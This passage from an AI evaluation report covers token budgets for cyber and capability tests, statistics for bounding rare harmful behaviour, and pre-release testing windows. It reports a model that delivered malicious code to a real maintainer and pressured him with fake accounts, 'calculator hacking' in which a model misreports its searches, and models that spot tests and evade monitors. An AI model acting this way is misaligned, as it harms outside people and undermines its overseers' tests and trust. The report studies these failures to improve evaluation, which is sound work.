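where y(cap) is the success rate at the full budget and y(cap/2) is the rate at half of it. Dividing by log10(2), which is about 0.30, converts the gain from one doubling into the gain from a tenfold increase. If a model scores 57% with 5 million tokens and 60% with 10 million, g is 3/0.30, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. The researchers treat a curve as level when g is below 1, which means that the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

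By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million. All six had levelled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early and the later ones mostly kept improving. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also finds that the largest useful budget has grown over time, but the gain per token shows no consistent trend.

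The measure is better at showing that a curve is rising than that it has stopped rising. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, each successful attempt adds 0.2 percentage points to the score. One success in the second half of the budget gives a g of 0.7, which counts as level, but two give 1.3, which is too high to count as level. With FrontierMath's 12 problems, one such success raises g to 5.5.

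A flat curve can also be misleading when a task needs a minimum amount of work. According to AISI, no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who counted only complete attacks and stopped at 20 million would have found no successes at 10 or 20 million, and so a g of zero. The study avoids this problem by giving credit for each of the 32 steps. Even so, two models' curves levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have got stuck early in the attack, while the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview had completed most of the steps.

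Looking at how failed attempts ended helps an evaluator decide whether to count them. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, between 92% and 100% of the failed attempts ended because the model kept giving the same answer. More tokens would probably not have helped those attempts, though a better scaffold might have. On TerminalBench, 39% of the failures in the condition with feedback had used up the whole budget. Those attempts were unfinished, so an evaluator shouldn't count them as evidence that the model lacks the ability. Reporting the share of unfinished attempts requires no new data, since the evaluator already has the records.

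### One long attempt or many short ones

An evaluator can use 50 million tokens on one long attempt or on fifty attempts of 1 million each. The long attempt lets an agent build on its earlier work and fix mistakes. The short ones give it fresh starts, which help when success depends on having the right idea early. But if the task takes 30 million tokens, every 1-million-token attempt will fail, no matter how many the evaluator runs.

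McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt using the whole budget with ten attempts using a tenth each, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. On the three benchmarks where the agent uses tools, splitting added only 3 to 6 points, and only when the total budget was close to the cap. Newer models gained less from the split. On FrontierMath, three of the four newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

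HealthBench scores therefore improved a great deal with more attempts, but not with longer ones. Even if a model's single-attempt scores stay flat as attempts get longer, it might still succeed when a user asks ten times and can recognise the best answer.

Whether a model does better with separate tries or with feedback can depend on its token budget. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 tried 15 hard coding tasks. With 1,000 tokens per task, it solved 80% using separate tries and 58% using a single loop of writing, testing and revising. With 5,000 tokens, it solved 78% using separate tries and 93% using the loop. The loop needed enough tokens for several rounds before the model could benefit from the test results.

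At very large budgets, long attempts seem to lose some of this advantage. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rated their solutions in Elo points, the chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Repeated independent sampling gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, because if one side draws ten solutions and the other draws one from the same source, the odds are 10 to 1 that the first side has the best solution. The agents kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but at the largest budgets all four were gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase.

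An evaluator who wants to show that a model can't do something should first give each attempt enough tokens to finish the work, then use any remaining tokens for more attempts. This takes a lot of compute, since five attempts of 50 million tokens each add up to 250 million tokens for a single task.

### Budgets and time horizons

The choice of budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026, using a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, that the time horizon of leading models on cyber tasks, at an 80% success rate, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI later found that raising the budget to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An increase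 of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months.

The trend steepens because newer models gain more from extra tokens. To find out why, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two of five attempts solved it. Newer models could reach more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis and solved those tasks more reliably on five, but they used fewer tokens per solution on only four. A small budget hides much of this progress because it stops an agent before it can finish the harder tasks.

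The 14-hour estimate is rough because it exceeds the longest task in AISI's suite, which takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI keeps the 2.5 million cap because, without it, models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon. That is a good reason to use a small budget when comparing models over time, but a horizon measured under the cap is a poor guide to what an attacker could do.

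Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, measured cyber horizons separately, with ten security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the best models had horizons of about three hours at a 50% success rate and 2 million tokens. The summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* adds that rerunning GPT-5.3 Codex's failures with 10 million tokens raised its horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Part of that increase may be due to the second attempt rather than the larger budget. A model that succeeds 40% of the time on the first try will succeed 64% of the time if it can retry each failure once.

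### How fast the need for tokens could grow

AISI compared the fewest tokens with which any agent had solved each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks with the time a skilled person needs for the same task. The two are related by a power law:

tokens ∝ (human time)^b

with b between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. If b is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice the tokens. If b is 0.7, it needs about 62% more.

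*AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026) suggests that something similar happens in chip design, where GPT models made more tool calls and worked longer on circuits with more components. But a model that uses more tokens isn't necessarily more capable. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million.

If horizons double every 4.7 months, they double 12/4.7 = 2.55 times a year, so the length of task that a model can complete grows by a factor of 2^2.55, or 5.9. The tokens needed for a task at the horizon then grow 5.9-fold a year if b is 1 and 5.9^0.7 = 3.5-fold if b is 0.7. Starting from 50 million tokens per attempt, that gives:

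| Exponent b | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 50 million | 170 million | 600 million |
| 1.0 | 50 million | 290 million | 1.7 billion |

These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast, because they assume that the relation between human time and tokens stays the same as models improve, and there is evidence that it doesn't. AISI measured the 4.7-month doubling at a fixed token budget, so models were completing longer tasks without extra tokens. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. If these efficiency gains continue, the number of tokens needed will grow more slowly than in the table.

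It could also grow faster. The same calculation gives 7-fold to 17-fold growth a year with the steeper trend of doubling every 2.9 months. AISI also says that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week of work. Taken literally, those figures imply an exponent above 1. Some evaluations already use budgets of this size. In MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens to get further than earlier models could.

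*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Greenblatt, 2026) separates two reasons for rising token use. Models take on larger tasks, and they may also use more tokens on the same task. The calculation above covers only the growth from larger tasks. That growth doesn't mean AI is becoming less economical, since a person also charges more for a week's work than for an hour's, but the evaluator still has to pay for the extra tokens.

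### Why falling prices don't solve the problem

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year, based on the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks at different times. The decline was fastest just after a model first reached a score, at about 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. For example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

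The 13-fold fall in price applies to an old score, which a newer and often much smaller model can now match. A test of the latest model has to run on that model, and on the hardest tasks it might be able to do, so dividing 13 by the growth in tokens does not show that tests will become two to four times cheaper every year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen even as the price of a given level of performance fell, because larger models and longer reasoning used up the savings.

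Falling prices make one expensive success a useful early warning. If an attack costs $1 million in tokens today, a 13-fold annual fall would bring it to about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. In his 2026 lecture *RL for LLMs*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown suggested that what costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. That would be a 10,000-fold fall, far faster than any rate Roodman and Bye found. But at their slower rate, defenders would still have only a year or two between the first expensive success and a cheap one.

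### Objections to large budgets

Critics can fairly object that a test with feedback tells the model after every answer whether it was right, which few real users could do. The objection is strongest for Humanity's Last Exam, where the extra tokens added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. Feedback hardly mattered on FrontierMath, where the gains were 11.9 points with it and 11.4 without.

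Even when models got no feedback, the study counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right, though a user wouldn't know which answer to trust. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench. Rates didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct solution kept it.

The objection is much weaker for cyberattacks, because an attacker's agent can see whether it has got into a machine. Similarly, a programmer's agent can run the tests. An evaluation should include this kind of feedback whenever the threat model does. If a model gets feedback on exam questions, the report should also give its score without feedback.

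Prices also don't support the objection that evaluators are testing budgets no attacker could afford. In AISI's tests, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the cost of attempting a network attack with 100 million tokens as about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheapest model got less far. Evaluators' bills are large because they repeat such attempts over many tasks and models, whereas an attacker may need only one success.

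Brown argues that the usual budgets for safety tests are far too small. Brown estimates that these tests typically cost less than $100, while a determined state could spend $10 million. That sum would pay for about 118,000 attempts of 100 million tokens each, at $85 per attempt.

Cost per success, a measure that Irregular proposed, helps to show which attackers would want a large budget. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If tokens cost $0.20 per million and every attempt uses its whole budget, a success costs $8 with the small budget ($0.40/0.05) and $33 with the large one ($10/0.30). A criminal who will attack any company with weak defences would choose the short attempts. A spy agency that wants one particular target would be willing to pay $33, and if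 that target is impossible to break into with 2 million tokens, no number of short attempts will work.

AISI suggests choosing the budget at which the cost per success is lowest, to avoid paying for tokens that achieve little. This is a sensible way to estimate what an ordinary attacker would spend. But stopping there is a poor choice when a low score would justify releasing the model, because a larger budget would produce more successes, even though each would cost more.

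### Choosing a budget when the curve keeps rising

The hardest objection to counting a failure only after the curve levels off is that many curves never do so within any budget an evaluator can afford. On those tasks, no failure would ever count. AISI is trying to define minimum informative budgets by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve new tasks. Where it does, evaluators can base the limit on the threat model instead. If the concern is a criminal group that could spend $10,000 on one target, the evaluator can report the success rate at $10,000 and add that the curve was still rising.

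Other measures of ability don't need the curve to level off. An evaluator can fix the success rate and report the number of tokens needed to reach it, such as 8 million for 50%, but this gives no figure for a model that never reaches 50%. An evaluator can also compare a model with people who have the same amount of money to spend, and report the largest budget at which the model does at least as well. If the model wins at $1,000 but loses at $10,000, the crossover lies between the two. This comparison takes account of the whole curve, but it requires paying experts to work at several budgets, and it gives no crossover if the model wins at all of them.

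In the talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes reporting performance as a curve and updating developers' safety frameworks for realistic heavy use. Brown also wants safety tests to include projections for budgets that nobody has tried. Suppose a model scores 20% with 1 million tokens and 40% with 10 million. If the score rises steadily with the logarithm of the budget, it should reach 60% with 100 million and 80% with a billion. AISI is developing methods for such forecasts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) make related forecasts as the number of queries grows, but a forecast for longer attempts has to predict how an agent will handle later parts of a task that it has never reached.

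A straight-line forecast could be wrong in either direction. It would be too high if there were a slowdown at large budgets like the one in *When Agents Slow Down*, and too low if a group of tasks became solvable only after 30 million tokens, as The Last Ones did. An evaluator should therefore check the forecast with some full-length attempts, and can save money by extending only the attempts that ran out of tokens. Suppose 500 attempts are capped at 10 million tokens each, and 200 succeed, 180 get stuck repeating themselves and 120 run out of tokens. Continuing those 120 to 100 million tokens each would take at most 10.8 billion more tokens, compared with 50 billion for 500 new full-length attempts. This requires saving the state of each attempt, and long attempts may take more time than the release schedule allows. For a grave hazard, the evaluator should also restart a few of the stuck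 attempts with a different scaffold, because extra tokens can't show whether the model or the scaffold was at fault.

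## How many trials does it take to show that a harmful behaviour is rare?

A model that can attack a network may do so only very rarely when nobody has asked it to. A developer needs to know how rarely before release, because leading models answer billions of queries a day. At that volume, a behaviour that occurs once in a million queries occurs thousands of times a day. To measure such a rate, the evaluator needs to run many separate trials rather than give each one more tokens.

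### The rule of three

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row are clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

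p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a 10% failure rate, it gives 30 trials, one more than the exact figure of 29 used in earlier sections. The table applies the rule to larger tests, with invented prices of one cent for a short answer and $10 for an agent's attempt.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures it allows in a million uses | Cost of short answers | Cost of agent attempts |
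|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | $10 | $10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | $300 | $300,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 | $30,000 | $30 million |

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate may well be zero, but the evaluator can't rule out 3,000 failures in a million uses. A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so an evaluator who sees one needs about 4.7 million trials to bring the bound down to one in a million. Even optstop, which adds extra caution for rates near zero, can't reduce these numbers.

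Repeating the same prompts doesn't produce independent trials. Suppose one prompt in 100 always triggers the behaviour and the rest never do. An evaluator who runs 50 prompts 20 times each has a 61% chance (0.99^50) of never seeing the behaviour in those 1,000 trials. With 1,000 different prompts, run once each, the chance would be 0.004%.

### The limits of testing alone

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that must fail less often than about once in a billion hours, such as an aircraft's flight controls. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand.

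Testing two safeguards separately can save trials, but only if they fail independently. Suppose a model attempts an attack once in 1,000 tasks, and a filter misses one attack in 1,000. If the failures are independent, an attack should get through once in a million tasks. About 3,000 trials of each part would be enough to support the two figures, compared with 3 million trials of the whole system. But a request that confuses the model may also confuse the filter. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to running several separately written versions of a program. Nobody could show by experiment that the versions failed independently at such low rates.

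Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, put the problem in terms of future use. If nobody knows anything about the failure rate beforehand, n clean trials make the chance that the next m uses are also clean about

n/(n + m)

A thousand clean trials therefore give only an even chance of another thousand clean uses, and a 0.1% chance of a clean million. For a 99% chance of a clean million, the developer would need 99 million clean trials. A developer with good reasons to expect a low failure rate would need fewer trials, but would then be relying more on those reasons than on the test.

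The argument is less discouraging for chatbots than for aircraft, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once and each answer takes seconds. A developer can afford to establish a bound of one in a million for short answers if an automatic grader can check them. Establishing the same bound for long agent tasks is far too expensive. The bound also isn't strict enough for a catastrophe that must not happen even once in billions of uses.

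### Forecasting from elicitation probabilities

Jones and colleagues get more information from each test query by measuring its elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model produces the behaviour when it answers the query once. A single answer shows only whether the model misbehaved that time. If the worst of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, asking each query once will almost certainly turn up no misbehaviour, but an evaluator who has measured that 0.1% can see that there is a risk.

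The forecast has four steps. The evaluator first estimates the elicitation probability p of every test query, then turns it into a score that spreads out very small probabilities:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Next, the evaluator takes the ten highest scores and notes what share of the test queries scored at least as high as each. With 1,000 queries, the share is 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth. A straight line fitted to these ten points gives two numbers, a and b:

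ln(share) = a × score + b

Finally, the evaluator extends the line. In n uses, the worst query should be roughly a one-in-n query, so setting the share to 1/n gives

score(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

and p = e^(−e^(−score)) turns the score back into a probability. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The extremes of many different quantities follow one of three patterns, and in the one that Jones and colleagues assume, the Gumbel pattern, these points approach a straight line.

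Suppose the line through the ten points has a = −8 and b = −22.4. Then score(n) = (ln n − 22.4)/8, which gives:

| Number of queries | Score | Worst query's elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (within the test) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (the whole test) | −1.94 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.65 | 0.55% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.36 | 2% |

The worst query in 100,000 uses should produce the behaviour about once in 50 tries. Someone who found that query and asked it 50 times would have a 64% chance of getting the behaviour at least once.

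Jones and colleagues forecast the combined risk across queries as well as the risk from the worst one, and found that the combined risk can be high even when no single query is very risky. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues tried to forecast whether models would give out information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers tested models on between 100 and 1,000 of these and used the results to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained as assistants.

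The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Larger tests reduced the average error from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to about 20 with 1,000. An evaluator should treat such a forecast as a warning of where trouble may appear, not as a bound like the one from the rule of three.

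Measuring the probabilities can also take a lot of computation. The researchers reduced this by calculating the probability of one particular sentence, which takes a single pass through the model, but a model can give the same information in many other words. To check for useful answers in any wording, they had to sample at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. In that smaller experiment, with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

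The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, with an average error of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. But how a model chooses between two written options may not reliably predict what it does as an agent during a long task. None of the experiments extrapolated beyond 1,000 times the size of the test, and the models tested are now old.

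Later work has built on the idea more than it has repeated the experiment. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), estimate each query's risk with a more efficient sampling method, then use extreme value theory to forecast the risk from unseen queries. This supports the general approach but doesn't test whether the 72% figure holds for newer models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives a method for estimating the probability of a single rare event directly and suggests using the results as inputs for the forecasts.

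*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses a method that reaches rare events in stages. Each stage raises the threshold for what counts as severe so that about a tenth of the cases pass, then looks for new cases among those. Six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million (0.1^6). At 1,000 trials per stage, that would take 6,000 trials instead of 3 million. The experiments covered answers that were too long or repetitive, which are easy to grade by degree. It is harder to grade how close a model has come to an attack.

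### When test queries stop resembling real use

All these calculations assume that the test queries are a fair sample of what users will ask. Suppose a model misbehaves in one coding task in 1,000 and never in ordinary conversation. If coding makes up 1% of the test, the measured rate will be about 10 failures per million queries. If coding then grows to 30% of real use, the actual rate will be 300 per million. A larger test with the old mix of queries would still give a rate of about 10 per million, only more precisely.

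OpenAI has measured how much ordinary changes in use matter. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next answer. They count the misbehaviour in these answers and compare it with misbehaviour in real use after release. For GPT-5.4, changes in what users asked would have thrown the predictions off by a factor of at most about 2.5 across the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked.

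Differences between the test environment and the real one caused larger forecasting errors. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but 35.2 occurred. They attribute most of the error to how the test reproduced the model's working environment.

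New capabilities are a more serious problem. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so no count from an earlier model could have predicted it. The researchers did find that an automated audit of the simulated answers would have caught it before release. A new ability can also change what people ask for. If earlier models couldn't manage a company's accounts, old conversations contain few requests to do so. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method works after such a jump in capability. Attackers also change their queries after seeing how a model responds, and Jones and colleagues didn't test their forecasts against this.

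### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it notices it is being tested. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that this awareness had already affected the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend.

Williams and colleagues measured how easy tests are to spot by showing GPT-5.2 complete records and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 99% to 100% of records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use and 5.1% of those from simulated deployment. It often relied on obvious clues, such as questions that looked like an exam. When it wasn't asked, it mentioned the possibility of an alignment test much less often, in 27% of runs on a set of tests for scheming and 0.02% of real conversations.

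Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's agent safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its score a lot, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. For example, a model that thinks it is taking a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in real use. Bias from recognising a test can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

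### The replay of AISI's incident

AISI's cyber tests in July 2026 show that a model's behaviour in a test can be hard to interpret. AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag task with internet access. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, though AISI (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

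Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools so nothing could reach the internet. They added evidence to the model's summary of its earlier work that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every sample, even though it usually said an attack would harm a real person when asked directly. After they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Thousands of acceptable answers to direct questions would therefore have been poor evidence of what this model does in the middle of a long task.

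The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it didn't, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
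| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros are only limited evidence that these models are safe. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was difficult, so it might attack an easier target. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test than Mythos 5, which considered that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the newer models' lower attack rates to better alignment.

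For GPT-6 Astra, the test may instead overstate how freely the model would attack on the real internet. It wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and a model that treats everything as fake may attack more freely. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. But Mythos 5 also wrongly described real people as simulated, so AISI's researchers advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model describes its surroundings as fake.

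### More trials don't remove the bias

Running more trials reduces random error but not bias. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but in only 0.1% of tests, because it usually detects that it is being tested. After 100,000 trials, the evaluator would have a 95% interval of about 0.08% to 0.12%. A hundred times as many trials would make the interval ten times narrower, but it would still exclude the real-world rate of 1%.

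The rule of three can show how much recognition could cost. In the worst case, a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of the tests, only the other n × (1 − r) trials carry any information about real use, and the upper bound becomes

3/(n × (1 − r))

If 1,000 trials are clean but the model recognises 99% of them as tests, only ten count and the bound is 30%. If it recognises 5%, 950 count and the bound is 0.32%, so one trial from this more realistic set provides as much evidence as 95 from the other. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean trials gives a bound.

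Real models are probably not that extreme, since Hsu and Arnesen found that knowing about a test doesn't change behaviour by itself. But an evaluator who doesn't know how recognition affects a particular model can't correct for it. A more realistic test is then usually a better use of money than more trials of a test the model can easily spot.

### Realistic tests

Simulated deployment did fairly well as a forecast. In 13 cases, the frequency of a kind of prohibited content changed at least 1.5-fold between models, and Williams and colleagues predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them. Predictions based on deliberately difficult prompts were correct in 7. Most of the rates predicted by simulated deployment were within a factor of two to five of the true ones. But for GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The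 method was more useful when behaviour changed substantially, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

Even a realistic test needs a large sample to rule out something rare. Williams and colleagues checked about 700,000 answers from GPT-5.4's real use for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.0004% on the rate, but they set theirs at about 0.003% because they assumed that their audit might need ten examples to notice a new kind of misbehaviour and allowed for up to ten such kinds. They also point out that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million; the chance of seeing it is about 10%.

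Agents are harder to test realistically, because a test can't let an unreleased model change live systems. OpenAI has a second model imitate the tools' responses. In one experiment, a third model had to pick the real record from a pair. It chose the simulated one in 11.6% of cases when the imitating model had no extra help. That rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the imitating model could use the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) also describes simulated tasks that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use.

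Outside evaluators can't easily copy OpenAI's method because, as OpenAI acknowledges, developers usually can't share private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is good enough for a rough check on a chatbot. Williams and colleagues haven't shown that old chats can predict how an agent behaves.

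### Monitoring real use

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, adversarial audits, and monitoring during training and deployment. Monitoring after release avoids the problem of unrealistic queries and supplies far more trials than any test. A service with a million uses a day would produce in three days the 3 million trials needed to bound the failure rate at one in a million. If the monitor catches only 80% of failures, the bound after n uses with no detected failures is 3/(0.8 × n), so reaching one in a million takes 3.75 million such uses.

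Nobody knows the catch rate exactly, and it may be lowest for the worst failures. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a similar incident in its own tests, in which its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Monitoring also finds a failure only after the model has acted, which is too late if a single failure would be a catastrophe. For such harms, the developer needs safeguards that can block the action, and must test them.

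For less severe failures, monitoring can improve the next round of tests. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment, since the highest elicitation probability seen so far indicates how close a model is to failing. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after several incidents and built new tests from the failures. It found that models with better results on these tests also behaved more safely in real use.

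## How long can testing run before a release?

Tests that inform a release have to fit into the test window, the calendar time from when a model is ready to test until the decision to use or release it. Outside evaluators have recently had between three working days and about three weeks. They can buy more tokens and attempts in that time, but money can't speed up every step of an evaluation.

### Access times for outside evaluators

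*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the access times that developers and evaluators had published up to April 2026. The evaluators include Apollo Research, which looks for deception and scheming, and SecureBio, which looks for biological risks. Most of the times come from METR's reports and from system cards, where developers describe a new model's tests and safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked it.

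| Model | Release | Evaluator | Stated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or 3 weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | under 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
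| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The EU's Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days, or four weeks, appropriate for most large-scale risks and evaluation methods. Only GPT-5's testing may have met that standard. METR received a first version exactly four weeks before the release, but its evaluation took three weeks, and it isn't clear whether METR still had access in the final week. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which is 15% of what the Code suggests.

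A short testing window can keep an evaluator from giving a formal assessment. Apollo Research received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another two days later. Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected to need a long time to develop the necessary experiments.

Testers used to have more time before a release. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 about seven months before its release in March 2023, and the testers of GPT-4o had roughly two and a half months before its release in May 2024. METR had only six days with o1-preview in September 2024, and in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The earlier periods aren't directly comparable with METR's six days, because the early testers explored several versions of the models by hand.

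The published times may not be typical, because many developers don't say how long outside evaluators had. These times also leave out the developer's own tests, which can start earlier and run longer. An evaluator may have tested an earlier version of the model than the one the public received, and then even a long testing period provides less evidence about the released model.

### The pace of releases

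Google released four models in the seven weeks to November 18, 2026, or about one every 12 days, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, by the testing company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's larger releases have come about ten weeks apart. METR (2026) published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed 69 days later, on September 3, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) 75 days after that, on November 17. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came 73 days after Opus 4.5.

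Testing windows can overlap, so each model can be tested for weeks even when new models arrive quickly. If every model got four weeks of testing and a new one arrived about every 12 days, evaluators would be testing two or three models at any time (28/12.25 = 2.3). They would need more than twice the staff, unless some releases were too minor for a full round of tests. The delay would also be a problem for the developer, which would already have two newer models waiting by the time it released each one.

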